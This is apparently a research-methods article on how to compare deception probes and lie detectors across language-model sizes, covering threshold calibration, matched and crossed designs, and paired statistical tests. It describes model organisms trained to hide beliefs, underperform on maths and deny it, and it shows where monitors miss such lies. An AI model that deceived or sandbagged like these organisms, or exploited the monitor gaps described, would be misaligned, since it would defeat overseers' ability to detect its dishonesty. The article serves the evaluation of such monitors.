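A trend across families can have the opposite sign from the trends within them. Suppose a probe scores 0.70, 0.68 and 0.66 on the 1B, 3B and 8B models of one family, and 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86 on the 12B, 32B and 70B models of another. Scores fall with size in both families, but the rank correlation between size and score over all six models is +0.54, because the family with the larger models has the higher scores.

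The published per-model scores show how much the trends within releases vary. The table orders the models in each release by total parameters. "E2B" and "E4B" are Google's names for its two smallest Gemma 4 models.

| Release | Subject models | Apollo-style probe | Did-You-Lie probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 4B, 8B, 14B, 30B-A3B, 32B | 0.64, 0.74, 0.87, 0.86, 0.74 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.80, 0.82, 0.76 |
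| Qwen3.5 | 4B, 27B, 35B-A3B, 122B-A10B | 0.89, 0.95, 0.88, 0.86 | 0.82, 0.93, 0.88, 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 | 12B, 27B | 0.74, 0.81 | 0.72, 0.78 |
| Gemma 4 | E2B, E4B, 26B-A4B, 31B | 0.79, 0.83, 0.91, 0.95 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.77, 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS | 20B, 120B | 0.75, 0.80 | 0.74, 0.72 |

In Gemma 4, the Apollo-style probe improves with each larger model, while the Did-You-Lie probe gets worse after the second. The decline doesn't depend on the exact follow-up question, since the 31B model again had the lowest score of the four when the researchers asked whether the model had been honest or truthful. A study of Gemma 4 alone could therefore find that lie detection improves or deteriorates with size, depending on the probe. In Qwen3, both probes improve from 4B to 14B and then do worse on the 32B model.

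Comparing successive releases is even more informative. The last column shows a variant of the Apollo-style probe that Cooney and colleagues trained on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied instruction pairs.

| Older and newer model | Index | Apollo-style probe | Did-You-Lie probe | Apollo-style, varied training texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.6-27B | 42, 46 | 0.95, 0.84 | 0.93, 0.88 | 0.82, 0.92 |
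| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37, 44 | 0.88, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.86 | 0.91, 0.94 |
| GLM-4.7, GLM-5 | 42, 50 | 0.95, 0.94 | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| GLM-5, GLM-5.1 | 50, 51 | 0.94, 0.91 | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 | 47, 54 | 0.89, 0.84 | 0.78, 0.73 | 0.76, 0.78 |
| MiniMax M2, MiniMax M2.7 | 36, 50 | 0.72, 0.83 | 0.74, 0.84 | 0.66, 0.80 |

In five of the six pairs, the newer model is more capable and both probes do worse on it. On Kimi K2.6, the judge and the Unrelated Questions classifier also do worse. But the Apollo-style probe's results depend on its training texts, so the third and fourth columns alone are not enough to show that lie detection has begun to decline among the most capable models. With other training texts, this probe does no worse on any of the newer models. On the two 27B Qwen models, it goes from doing 11 points better on the older one to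 doing 10 points better on the newer one.

Over all 31 models, changing the training texts matters much less, lowering the rank correlation with the index from 0.52 to 0.44. The positive trend on prompted lying is therefore fairly robust, though with large exceptions. Changing the training texts may still reverse the ranking of any two particular models.

### When the alarm threshold hides a signal

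These scores are balanced accuracies, so they depend on the threshold as well as on how well the probe ranks the responses. Cooney and colleagues' other experiment shows how large the threshold's effect can be. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B to produce 13 "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to show a behaviour, in this case deception. Some assume that the user is female, others underperform on maths questions in English, and both kinds deny it when asked. The researchers kept only responses whose written reasoning showed that the model held the belief it was denying.

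| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

These are medians. The starting values are hard to reconcile with the per-model scores on the two base models, which are 0.95 and 0.84 for the Apollo-style probe and 0.93 and 0.88 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The exact size of the falls is therefore uncertain, but this doesn't affect the scores on trained lies.

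The Apollo-style probe's balanced accuracy has fallen almost to chance, but its AUROC is still 0.75, so it ranks a random lie above a random honest answer three times out of four. To see how both can be true, suppose the scores of lies and honest answers are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. An AUROC of 0.75 then puts their means 0.95 standard deviations apart. Suppose also that the scores of ordinary Alpaca responses have the same spread, and that the threshold flags 1% of them. The balanced accuracy then depends on where the scores of the new test's honest answers lie relative to those of the Alpaca responses.

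| Honest answers relative to Alpaca (standard deviations) | Lies caught | Honest answers flagged | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 lower | 3% | 0.2% | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Same | 8.5% | 1% | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| 1.85 higher | 68% | 32% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 4 higher | 99.6% | 95% | 0.52 | 0.75 |

Balanced accuracy can be close to 0.5 because the probe flags almost nothing or because it flags almost everything. In the second row, the threshold works exactly as intended, but balanced accuracy is still only 0.54 because a 1% limit on false alarms is strict for a probe this weak.

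The probe has also become worse at ranking. If the scores for lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, the best possible balanced accuracy is 0.83 at an AUROC of 0.91 and 0.68 at an AUROC of 0.75. Weaker ranking would explain a little under half of the fall from 0.85 to 0.52, and the position of the threshold would explain the rest. An operator could recover some of the loss by changing the threshold, but even the best threshold would miss about a third of the lies and flag about a third of the honest answers. The AUROC matters more for the representation claim, because it shows that the activations still carry some information even though balanced accuracy is near chance.

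Training alone does not explain the Apollo-style probe's low score either. The probe did no better on an untrained Qwen3.5-27B that was given the secret about the user's gender in a system prompt, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in that test, so training more likely explains its decline on the trained models.

How well a detection threshold carries over to new prompts varies between models. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. Each threshold was set for 5% false alarms on curated instructions and then applied to harmless prompts from real users. A linear probe on Llama-2-7B flagged 19.8% of these harmless prompts. A detector called MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of known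 benign and malicious prompts, flagged 11.6% on Llama-3-8B, 23.6% on Llama-2-7B, 25.2% on Vicuna-7B and 27.2% on Mistral-7B. These models are nearly the same size but have different false alarm rates, so a researcher comparing two of them by balanced accuracy could easily mistake a difference in calibration for one in detectability.

A probe threshold set on one kind of text can flag more or less than intended on another. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), a threshold chosen to flag 10% of ordinary text flagged 3.8% on answers full of numbers and 12.7% on chat instructions.

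### False alarms per token, response or conversation

A "1% false positive rate" also needs a unit, either responses or tokens. Apollo Research's detection rate on the roleplaying set dropped from 96% to 73.2% when Cooney and colleagues corrected the unit. In their replication, they could reproduce the higher figure only by copying an apparent discrepancy between Apollo's paper and its released code. The probe's score for a response is the average over its tokens, so the threshold should be the average score that 1% of honest responses exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens of all calibration responses and took the value that 1% of the tokens exceed.

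Pooling tokens gives long responses more influence on the threshold. Suppose 98 of 100 honest calibration responses have 100 tokens each and average 1, with no token scoring above 2. The other two have 5 tokens each and average 4 and 5. These short responses contribute just 10 of the 9,810 tokens, so the pooled threshold is at most 2. Both exceed it, making the real false positive rate 2%. To allow only one false alarm in 100 responses, the threshold has to be 4. A lie that averages 3 exceeds the pooled threshold but not the correct one.

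The mistake could instead have lowered the detection rate. Scores for single tokens vary more than response averages, so if all responses had similar lengths and averages, the pooled threshold would be too high. Correcting the threshold lowered the rate, so more than 1% of Apollo's calibration responses must have averaged above the pooled threshold. Response length and variation between tokens differ from model to model, so the same code could overstate the detection rate on one model and understate it on another.

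*AgentDecept* sets thresholds and measures false alarms on single turns, but counts detections over whole trajectories. A trajectory is the complete record of an agent's work on a task. For falsification, the AUROC of 0.979 comes from 37 deceptive and 295 other trajectories.

| False alarms per neutral turn | Deceptive trajectories caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 | 18.9% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 | 56.8% |
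| 5% | 37 of 37 | 100% |

With so few deceptive trajectories, these estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for 21 of 37 runs from about 41% to 71%.

An operator who reviews whole trajectories needs the false positive rate per trajectory, which the table doesn't give. Trajectories in this benchmark average 16 turns, so a false positive rate of 2% per turn would produce at least one false alarm in 28% of them if false alarms on different turns were independent. The AUROC shows the actual rate was much lower. At the 2% setting, the probe missed 16 of the 37 deceptive trajectories. If a share *f* of the non-deceptive trajectories scored above the threshold, each of those 16 ranked below at least that share. So 1 − AUROC, which is 0.021, must be at least 16/37 × *f*, which means *f* is at most about 5%. At the 5% setting, this argument gives no limit because the probe missed no deceptive trajectories.

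Setting the threshold in the unit the operator cares about is simpler. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this for robots by taking one score per successful run and choosing a threshold that limits false alarms to 5% of such runs. The guarantee covers only runs under the same conditions as the calibration runs.

*AgentDecept* doesn't show whether large or small models are easier to monitor. Gemini models wrote the test transcripts, but the probe used the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed those transcripts.

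### Differences close to the maximum

Small gaps between high AUROC values are hard to interpret because AUROC can't exceed 1. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports, in an appendix, the AUROC of its lie detector on four Llama models. The last two columns below convert these values, assuming the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width.

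| Subject model | AUROC | Error (1 − AUROC) | Distance between classes (standard deviations) | Lies caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.981 | 0.019 | 2.93 | 73% |
| 3B | 0.989 | 0.011 | 3.24 | 82% |
| 8B | 0.993 | 0.007 | 3.48 | 87% |
| 70B | 0.995 | 0.005 | 3.64 | 91% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the AUROC rises by only 0.014, but the error (1 − AUROC) falls by almost three quarters. The distance between the classes grows by 0.71 standard deviations, enough to raise a probe's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.85. At a 1% false alarm rate, the share of missed lies would fall from 27% to 9%, a difference an operator would notice.

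None of these scales suits every purpose. The share of lies caught at a tolerable false positive rate suits the monitor claim, but it has to be measured directly because real scores seldom follow bell curves in the tails. For the representation claim, the distance between the classes is easier than AUROC to compare between high and low scores, but it also assumes that scores follow bell curves.

Label errors also matter more when AUROC is near its maximum. If 1% of the items in each class have the wrong label, a perfect detector has an AUROC of 0.99. This limit is the same for all models if they read the same text with the same labels. But if each model writes its own lies, the rate of wrong labels can differ between models, and a difference of half a percentage point could produce an AUROC gap of 0.005 between two perfect probes. That is more than twice the difference between the 8B and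 70B models in the table.

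## How to make a matched comparison

A matched comparison keeps the items, labels, class balance, metric and selection procedure the same for both models. For example, a researcher might compare two models from one family, with 3 and 70 billion parameters. The researcher asks both the same trivia questions, with instructions either to lie or to be honest, and fits a probe to each model to detect the lies.

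### The procedure

1. Before fitting anything, state the claim, the measure and the smallest difference that matters. A monitor claim could be that, at a false positive rate of 1% per response, the 70B model's probe catches at least 5 percentage points more lies. A representation claim could be that, on the same texts, its AUROC is at least 0.03 higher. Naming a minimum also makes it possible to conclude that there is no relevant difference. If the whole 95% interval for the AUROC difference lies between −0.03 and 0.03, the probes are equivalent for this purpose, while an interval from −0.10 to 0.08 leaves the question open. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such equivalence tests, and also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. A probe researcher can copy this check by fitting two probes to one model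 on different halves of the training data. If her method finds a clear difference between them, it would also find false differences between models. Both claims need this step.

2. Fix the items, labels and prevalence. Both models get the same questions, instructions and labelling rule, and half of each test set consists of lies. The training sets match in the same way. All responses to one question go on the same side of the split between training and test data. The researcher checks a sample of labels by hand for each model and counts what every filter removes. For the monitor claim, each model writes its own responses. For the representation claim, both models must also read the same responses.

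3. Choose the layer, the tokens and the threshold on separate data. The researcher could try the same ten relative depths on each model, or skip the search and fix one depth for both. The token rule has to mean the same thing for both models, and "the last four tokens" may cover different words if their tokenisers differ. She sets each threshold on honest responses like those the monitor will see. With 1,000 of them, a 1% threshold lies between the tenth- and eleventh-highest scores. Both claims require her to keep the test data out of these choices. The representation claim also requires an equally thorough search on each model, but needs no threshold if the measure is AUROC.

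4. Run the controls for each model. These are the score expected from guessing, a text-only baseline that sees everything the model saw, and a control task that shows how much the probe can memorise. The representation claim needs all three. The monitor claim needs only the comparison with guessing, though the text-only baseline tells the operator whether she needs activations at all.

5. Score the test items once, and save a row for every item and model with the question, the label, the score, the alarm, and which model wrote and which model read the response. Both claims need these rows, because two averages are not enough for a paired test.

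6. Calculate the difference on the same items and give an interval for it. This step, too, is necessary for both claims.

### When the models' usable items differ

Step 2 is difficult when a filter keeps different questions for each model. Dropping the filter would let in questions that the model can't lie about because it doesn't know the answers. *Inside-Out* (2025) gives another reason to use only questions the model can answer. If a researcher labels a model's own answers as right or wrong, the right ones come mostly from questions it knows and the wrong ones from questions it doesn't. A probe trained on those labels may learn to detect whether the model knows the answer, without learning to tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

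In this invented example, a researcher starts with 400 easy and 1,000 hard questions and keeps, for each model, only those it can answer. Half of the responses in each group are lies, and the scores are balanced accuracies.

| | Usable questions (easy, hard) | Score, easy | Score, hard | Score, own mix | Score, 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model's probe | 320, 80 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
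| Large model's probe | 390, 910 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.766 | 0.81 |

The small model's probe does worse on both easy and hard questions, but it has the higher overall score because more of its questions are easy. With 80% easy questions, it scores 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.84. The large model's probe has only 30% easy questions and scores 0.3 × 0.92 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.766. If half the questions were easy for both, the small model's probe would score 0.75 and the large model's 0.81.

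The simplest fix is to keep only the questions that both models can answer. Here at most 400 remain, so the researcher discards at least 900 of the large model's 1,300, and four fifths of those left are easy. If the large model's probe did as well on the shared easy questions as on the other easy ones, and likewise for the hard questions, it would score 0.876 against 0.84. The hard questions that a small model can answer are probably the easiest of the hard ones, so the comparison is fair to both models but gives little evidence about difficult questions.

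Reweighting keeps all the questions. Each question's weight is its group's target share divided by the group's actual share. For the small model, a hard question counts 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 times and an easy one 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 times. Epidemiologists compare death rates between countries in the same way, by applying each country's age-specific rates to one age distribution.

Reweighting makes the result less precise, because the small model's score now depends heavily on 80 hard questions. With one response per question, the standard error of that score rises from about 1.7 to 2.9 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.0 points, so the large model's 6-point lead is only about two standard errors.

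The researcher should define "easy" and "hard" before seeing any probe scores and without using either of the two models, for example by counting how many other models answer each question correctly. Finer groups match the items more closely but leave fewer items in each group. If one model has no usable items in a group, reweighting cannot make up for the missing items, so she has to leave that group out and report that she did. The overall AUROC is not the average of the two groups' AUROCs, because it also counts pairs with one easy and one hard item. Instead of averaging, she can weight each pair by the product of its two items' weights.

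### Who wrote the text and who reads it

Even when the questions are matched, the two models write different answers. In a crossed design, the researcher runs each model on both models' responses and records its activations each time, which gives four scores instead of two. The AUROCs in this table are invented.

| | Text by the small model | Text by the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the small model | 0.80 | 0.72 |
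| Probe on the large model | 0.88 | 0.82 |

The usual comparison tests each probe on its own model's text. It uses only the scores of 0.80 and 0.82, so the two models look almost equally easy to monitor.

Comparing the scores within a column shows the effect of changing the reader while the text stays the same. The large model's probe scores higher than the small model's by 0.08 on the small model's text and by 0.10 on the large model's text, an average gain of 0.09. The scores within a row show how the same reader does on text from different writers. The small model's probe scores 0.08 lower on the large model's text than on the small model's, and the large model's probe scores 0.06 lower, an average drop of 0.07. The usual difference always equals the average gain minus the average drop, here 0.09 − 0.07 = 0.02. In this example, the large model's activations are much better for detecting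 lies, but its lies are also harder to detect.

The same four numbers show whether probes do better on their own model's text. The two own-text scores average 0.81 and the other two average 0.80. An advantage of only 0.01 would suggest that the probes rely mostly on something any model can pick up by reading.

The monitor claim depends on the scores of 0.80 and 0.82, since an operator gets a model's text and its activations together. The reader effect of 0.09 is better evidence for the representation claim, provided it remains after the controls. Each probe should train on equal numbers of responses from both models. Otherwise, the scores on the other model's text also include the drop in performance from switching sources, which Hollinsworth and colleagues found can differ between models.

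Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built detectors on five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and tested each detector on text from all five. The detectors look for invented names, dates and citations in long answers, and combine a linear probe with small trainable additions to the model's weights. A detector's AUROC on another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text. Detectors on larger models did better whichever model wrote the text, and all detectors did better on text from smaller models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that text from larger models includes correct facts that smaller models haven't learned, so detectors on smaller models can't identify them as correct.

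These effects work against each other when each probe reads its own model's text. In the study's main test, linear probes had AUROCs of 0.854 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.867 on Llama-3.3-70B. That small gap may understate how much better the 70B model is as a reader. However, according to the study, detectors on larger models also had more trainable parameters in the crossed test, which may explain part of their lead. The labels could affect the comparison between writers too. They came from a language model with web search, which found 81% of the errors in a set with planted mistakes and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. If it makes more mistakes on obscure facts, and larger models mention more such facts, the larger models' text will seem harder for every detector.

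Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used a related design to test whether a model's activations contain information about its own errors that other models' activations lack. Their probes predict whether a model will answer a question correctly from activations on the question alone. On three sets of factual questions, the probe on Qwen3-32B's own activations predicted its correctness with an AUROC 0.006 to 0.014 below that of the best probe on a model with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The main models agreed in success or failure on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe can predict one model's errors fairly well from another model's difficulty with the same question.

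Ashuach and colleagues then tested the probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. On the trivia set, each model's own probe now led by 0.015 to 0.034, but on one of the two maths sets, none of them did. This is evidence that activations contain some information specific to the model, at least about facts. But the test exaggerates the advantage an operator would get on ordinary traffic, because a probe that tracks whether the other model will succeed is always wrong on these questions.

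### Paired tests

Suppose both probes judge the same 400 responses, half of them lies.

| | Large model's probe right | Large model's probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model's probe right | 300 | 25 |
| Small model's probe wrong | 45 | 30 |

The large model's probe is 86.25% accurate and the small model's is 81.25% accurate. McNemar's test uses only the 70 responses that exactly one probe judged correctly. The large model's probe was correct on 45 of these and the small model's on 25. If the probes were equally accurate, either would be equally likely to be the correct one on each of these responses, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.02.

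A test that treats the two accuracies as results from separate samples gives a *p*-value of about 0.055. It ignores the fact that the probes tend to succeed and fail on the same items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a paired difference as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × *r*)

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two accuracies and *r* is the correlation between the two models' results on the same items. Here *r* is 0.37, which lowers the standard error from 2.6 points to 2.1. The 95% interval for the difference narrows from between −0.1 and 10.1 points to between 0.9 and 9.1. With separate samples, the researcher would need about 630 responses per model for the same precision.

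For a monitor with a fixed false positive rate, she can apply McNemar's test to the lies alone, since the question is which probe catches more of them. She also has to check that both probes' false positive rates on the test set are close to the intended rate.

AUROC needs a different method because it depends on pairs of items. DeLong's test, which Elizabeth DeLong and colleagues published in 1988, calculates the share of each item's pairs that the probe ranks correctly. The table below shows these shares for the ten responses from the beginning, where the AUROC was 0.75, and adds invented scores for a second model.

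| Response | Scores, models A and B | Correct pairs, model A | Correct pairs, model B | Difference in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive 1 | 9, 9 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| Deceptive 2 | 7, 8 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0.17 |
| Deceptive 3 | 6, 7 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0.17 |
| Deceptive 4 | 2, 3 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0.17 |
| Honest 1 | 8, 6 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Honest 2 | 5, 5 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 |
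| Honest 3 | 4, 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 |
| Honest 4 | 3, 2 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.25 |
| Honest 5 | 1, 1 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Honest 6 | 0, 0 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |

The last column averages 0.125 over the deceptive responses and also over the honest ones, which is the difference between the AUROCs of 0.875 and 0.75. The variance of this difference is the column's variance among the deceptive responses divided by 4, plus its variance among the honest ones divided by 6. That gives 0.0017 + 0.0073 = 0.0090, and a standard error of 0.095. Model B's lead is therefore about 1.3 standard errors, though a real test needs far more than ten items for this approximation to hold.

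The paired bootstrap works for any measure, including reweighted scores and the effects in a crossed design. The researcher draws a random sample of the test questions with replacement, equal in size to the full set. She calculates both models' scores on the same draw and subtracts one from the other. She repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Drawing separate questions for each model would lose the benefit of pairing.

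If several responses share a question, she has to resample whole questions, each with all its responses. McNemar's and DeLong's tests in their basic form treat every response as independent. Miller describes a maths benchmark with 250 questions, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 items as independent gives a standard error of 0.86 points, but allowing for the shared questions raises it to 1.62. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also resamples whole questions, and cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

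The 400 responses above might be an honest and a deceptive answer to each of 200 questions. If the large model's advantage on one answer has a correlation of 0.5 with its advantage on the other, the standard error rises to 2.5 points and the *p*-value to about 0.05. The correlation can also be negative, for example when a probe gives high scores to every answer on some topic and so is right about the lies but wrong about the honest answers. The simple formula then overstates the uncertainty. Resampling by question accounts for both positive and negative correlations.

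None of these intervals includes the uncertainty from training the probes. The researcher can estimate it by refitting both probes on, say, 20 resamples of the training questions, using the same resample for both models each time.

Miller's formula for sample size shows how many items she needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the 5% level,

number of independent items = 7.85 × *v* / *d*²

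where *v* is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on one item. In the example, *v* is 0.17, so a difference of 5 points takes about 540 responses and one of 2 points about 3,400. Most of the test sets in this field are too small for the second.

Comparing several sizes requires another correction. Four models make six pairs, and Holm's method multiplies the smallest *p*-value by six, which turns 0.02 into 0.12. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applied this method to nine models' published accuracies on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. After correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant. The test had to be unpaired because results for individual questions were not public. With a paired test, more of the gaps might have been significant.

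### Objections to matching

Matching can remove the behaviour that the comparison was supposed to measure. If both models read the same lies, for example, the test leaves out any difference in how they lie. That difference matters for the monitor claim, so its test uses each model's own text. The crossed design also keeps the difference, as the effect of the writer. But if only the large model shows a behaviour, such as a deception that takes many steps, there is no small-model example to match it with, and no reweighting can turn the large model's score into a comparison.

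Deployed monitors never run on matched data. An operator's traffic won't contain 50% lies or equal numbers of easy and hard questions, so it makes sense to use the expected traffic as the target for reweighting. In the earlier example, the large model's probe leads on both easy and hard questions, so it would lead on any mix. If each probe led in one group, the better monitor would depend on the traffic, and a single overall score would hide this.

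The crossed design takes less extra computation than it may seem, because once the responses exist, each model only has to read the other's text, not write anything new. The number of sets of activations rises from two to four for two models, and from 5 to 25 for five. Average activations at all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B for 2,000 responses take up about 1.3 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The researcher can refit probes and run control tasks on these saved activations without running the language model again. Chandrahas offers the paired tests, resampling by group and Holm's correction in a free library that runs on a laptop, but its tests compare averages of item scores, so AUROC needs a separate calculation.

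Labelling is often the larger expense, and sharing labelled items between models can reduce it. Obeso and colleagues found that a detector on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model did about as well when trained on labelled text from Llama-3.1-8B as when trained on the Mistral model's own text, with AUROCs within 0.02 of each other. A researcher who still can't afford every control can make the narrower monitor claim, which doesn't need the control tasks or the crossed design.

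### What to report

| What to report | Monitor claim | Representation claim |
|---|---|---|
| The claim, the main measure and the smallest relevant difference, all fixed before the test | Needed | Needed |
| For each model: number of questions and responses, who wrote them, prevalence, number removed by each filter, label errors in a checked sample | Needed | Needed |
| Scores for each difficulty group and the mix behind the overall score, if usable items differ | Needed, with the expected traffic as the mix | Needed |
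| Layer, token rule, number of settings tried and the data used to choose them | Needed | Needed, with equal search effort |
| Source and unit of the threshold, with the true and false positive rates on the test set | Needed | Not needed if the measure is AUROC |
| Score expected from guessing, including the majority-class baseline for any accuracy | Needed | Needed |
| Text-only baseline with the same input as the model | Only to justify using activations | Needed |
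| Width, number of training examples and control-task results | Number of training examples only | Needed |
| All four scores of the crossed design | Own-text scores only | Needed |
| Difference with a 95% interval, number of questions resampled and number of model pairs tested | Needed | Needed |
| Spread of the difference over refitted probes | Needed | Needed |
| A file with the label and both models' scores for every item | Needed for others to run paired tests | Needed for others to run paired tests |
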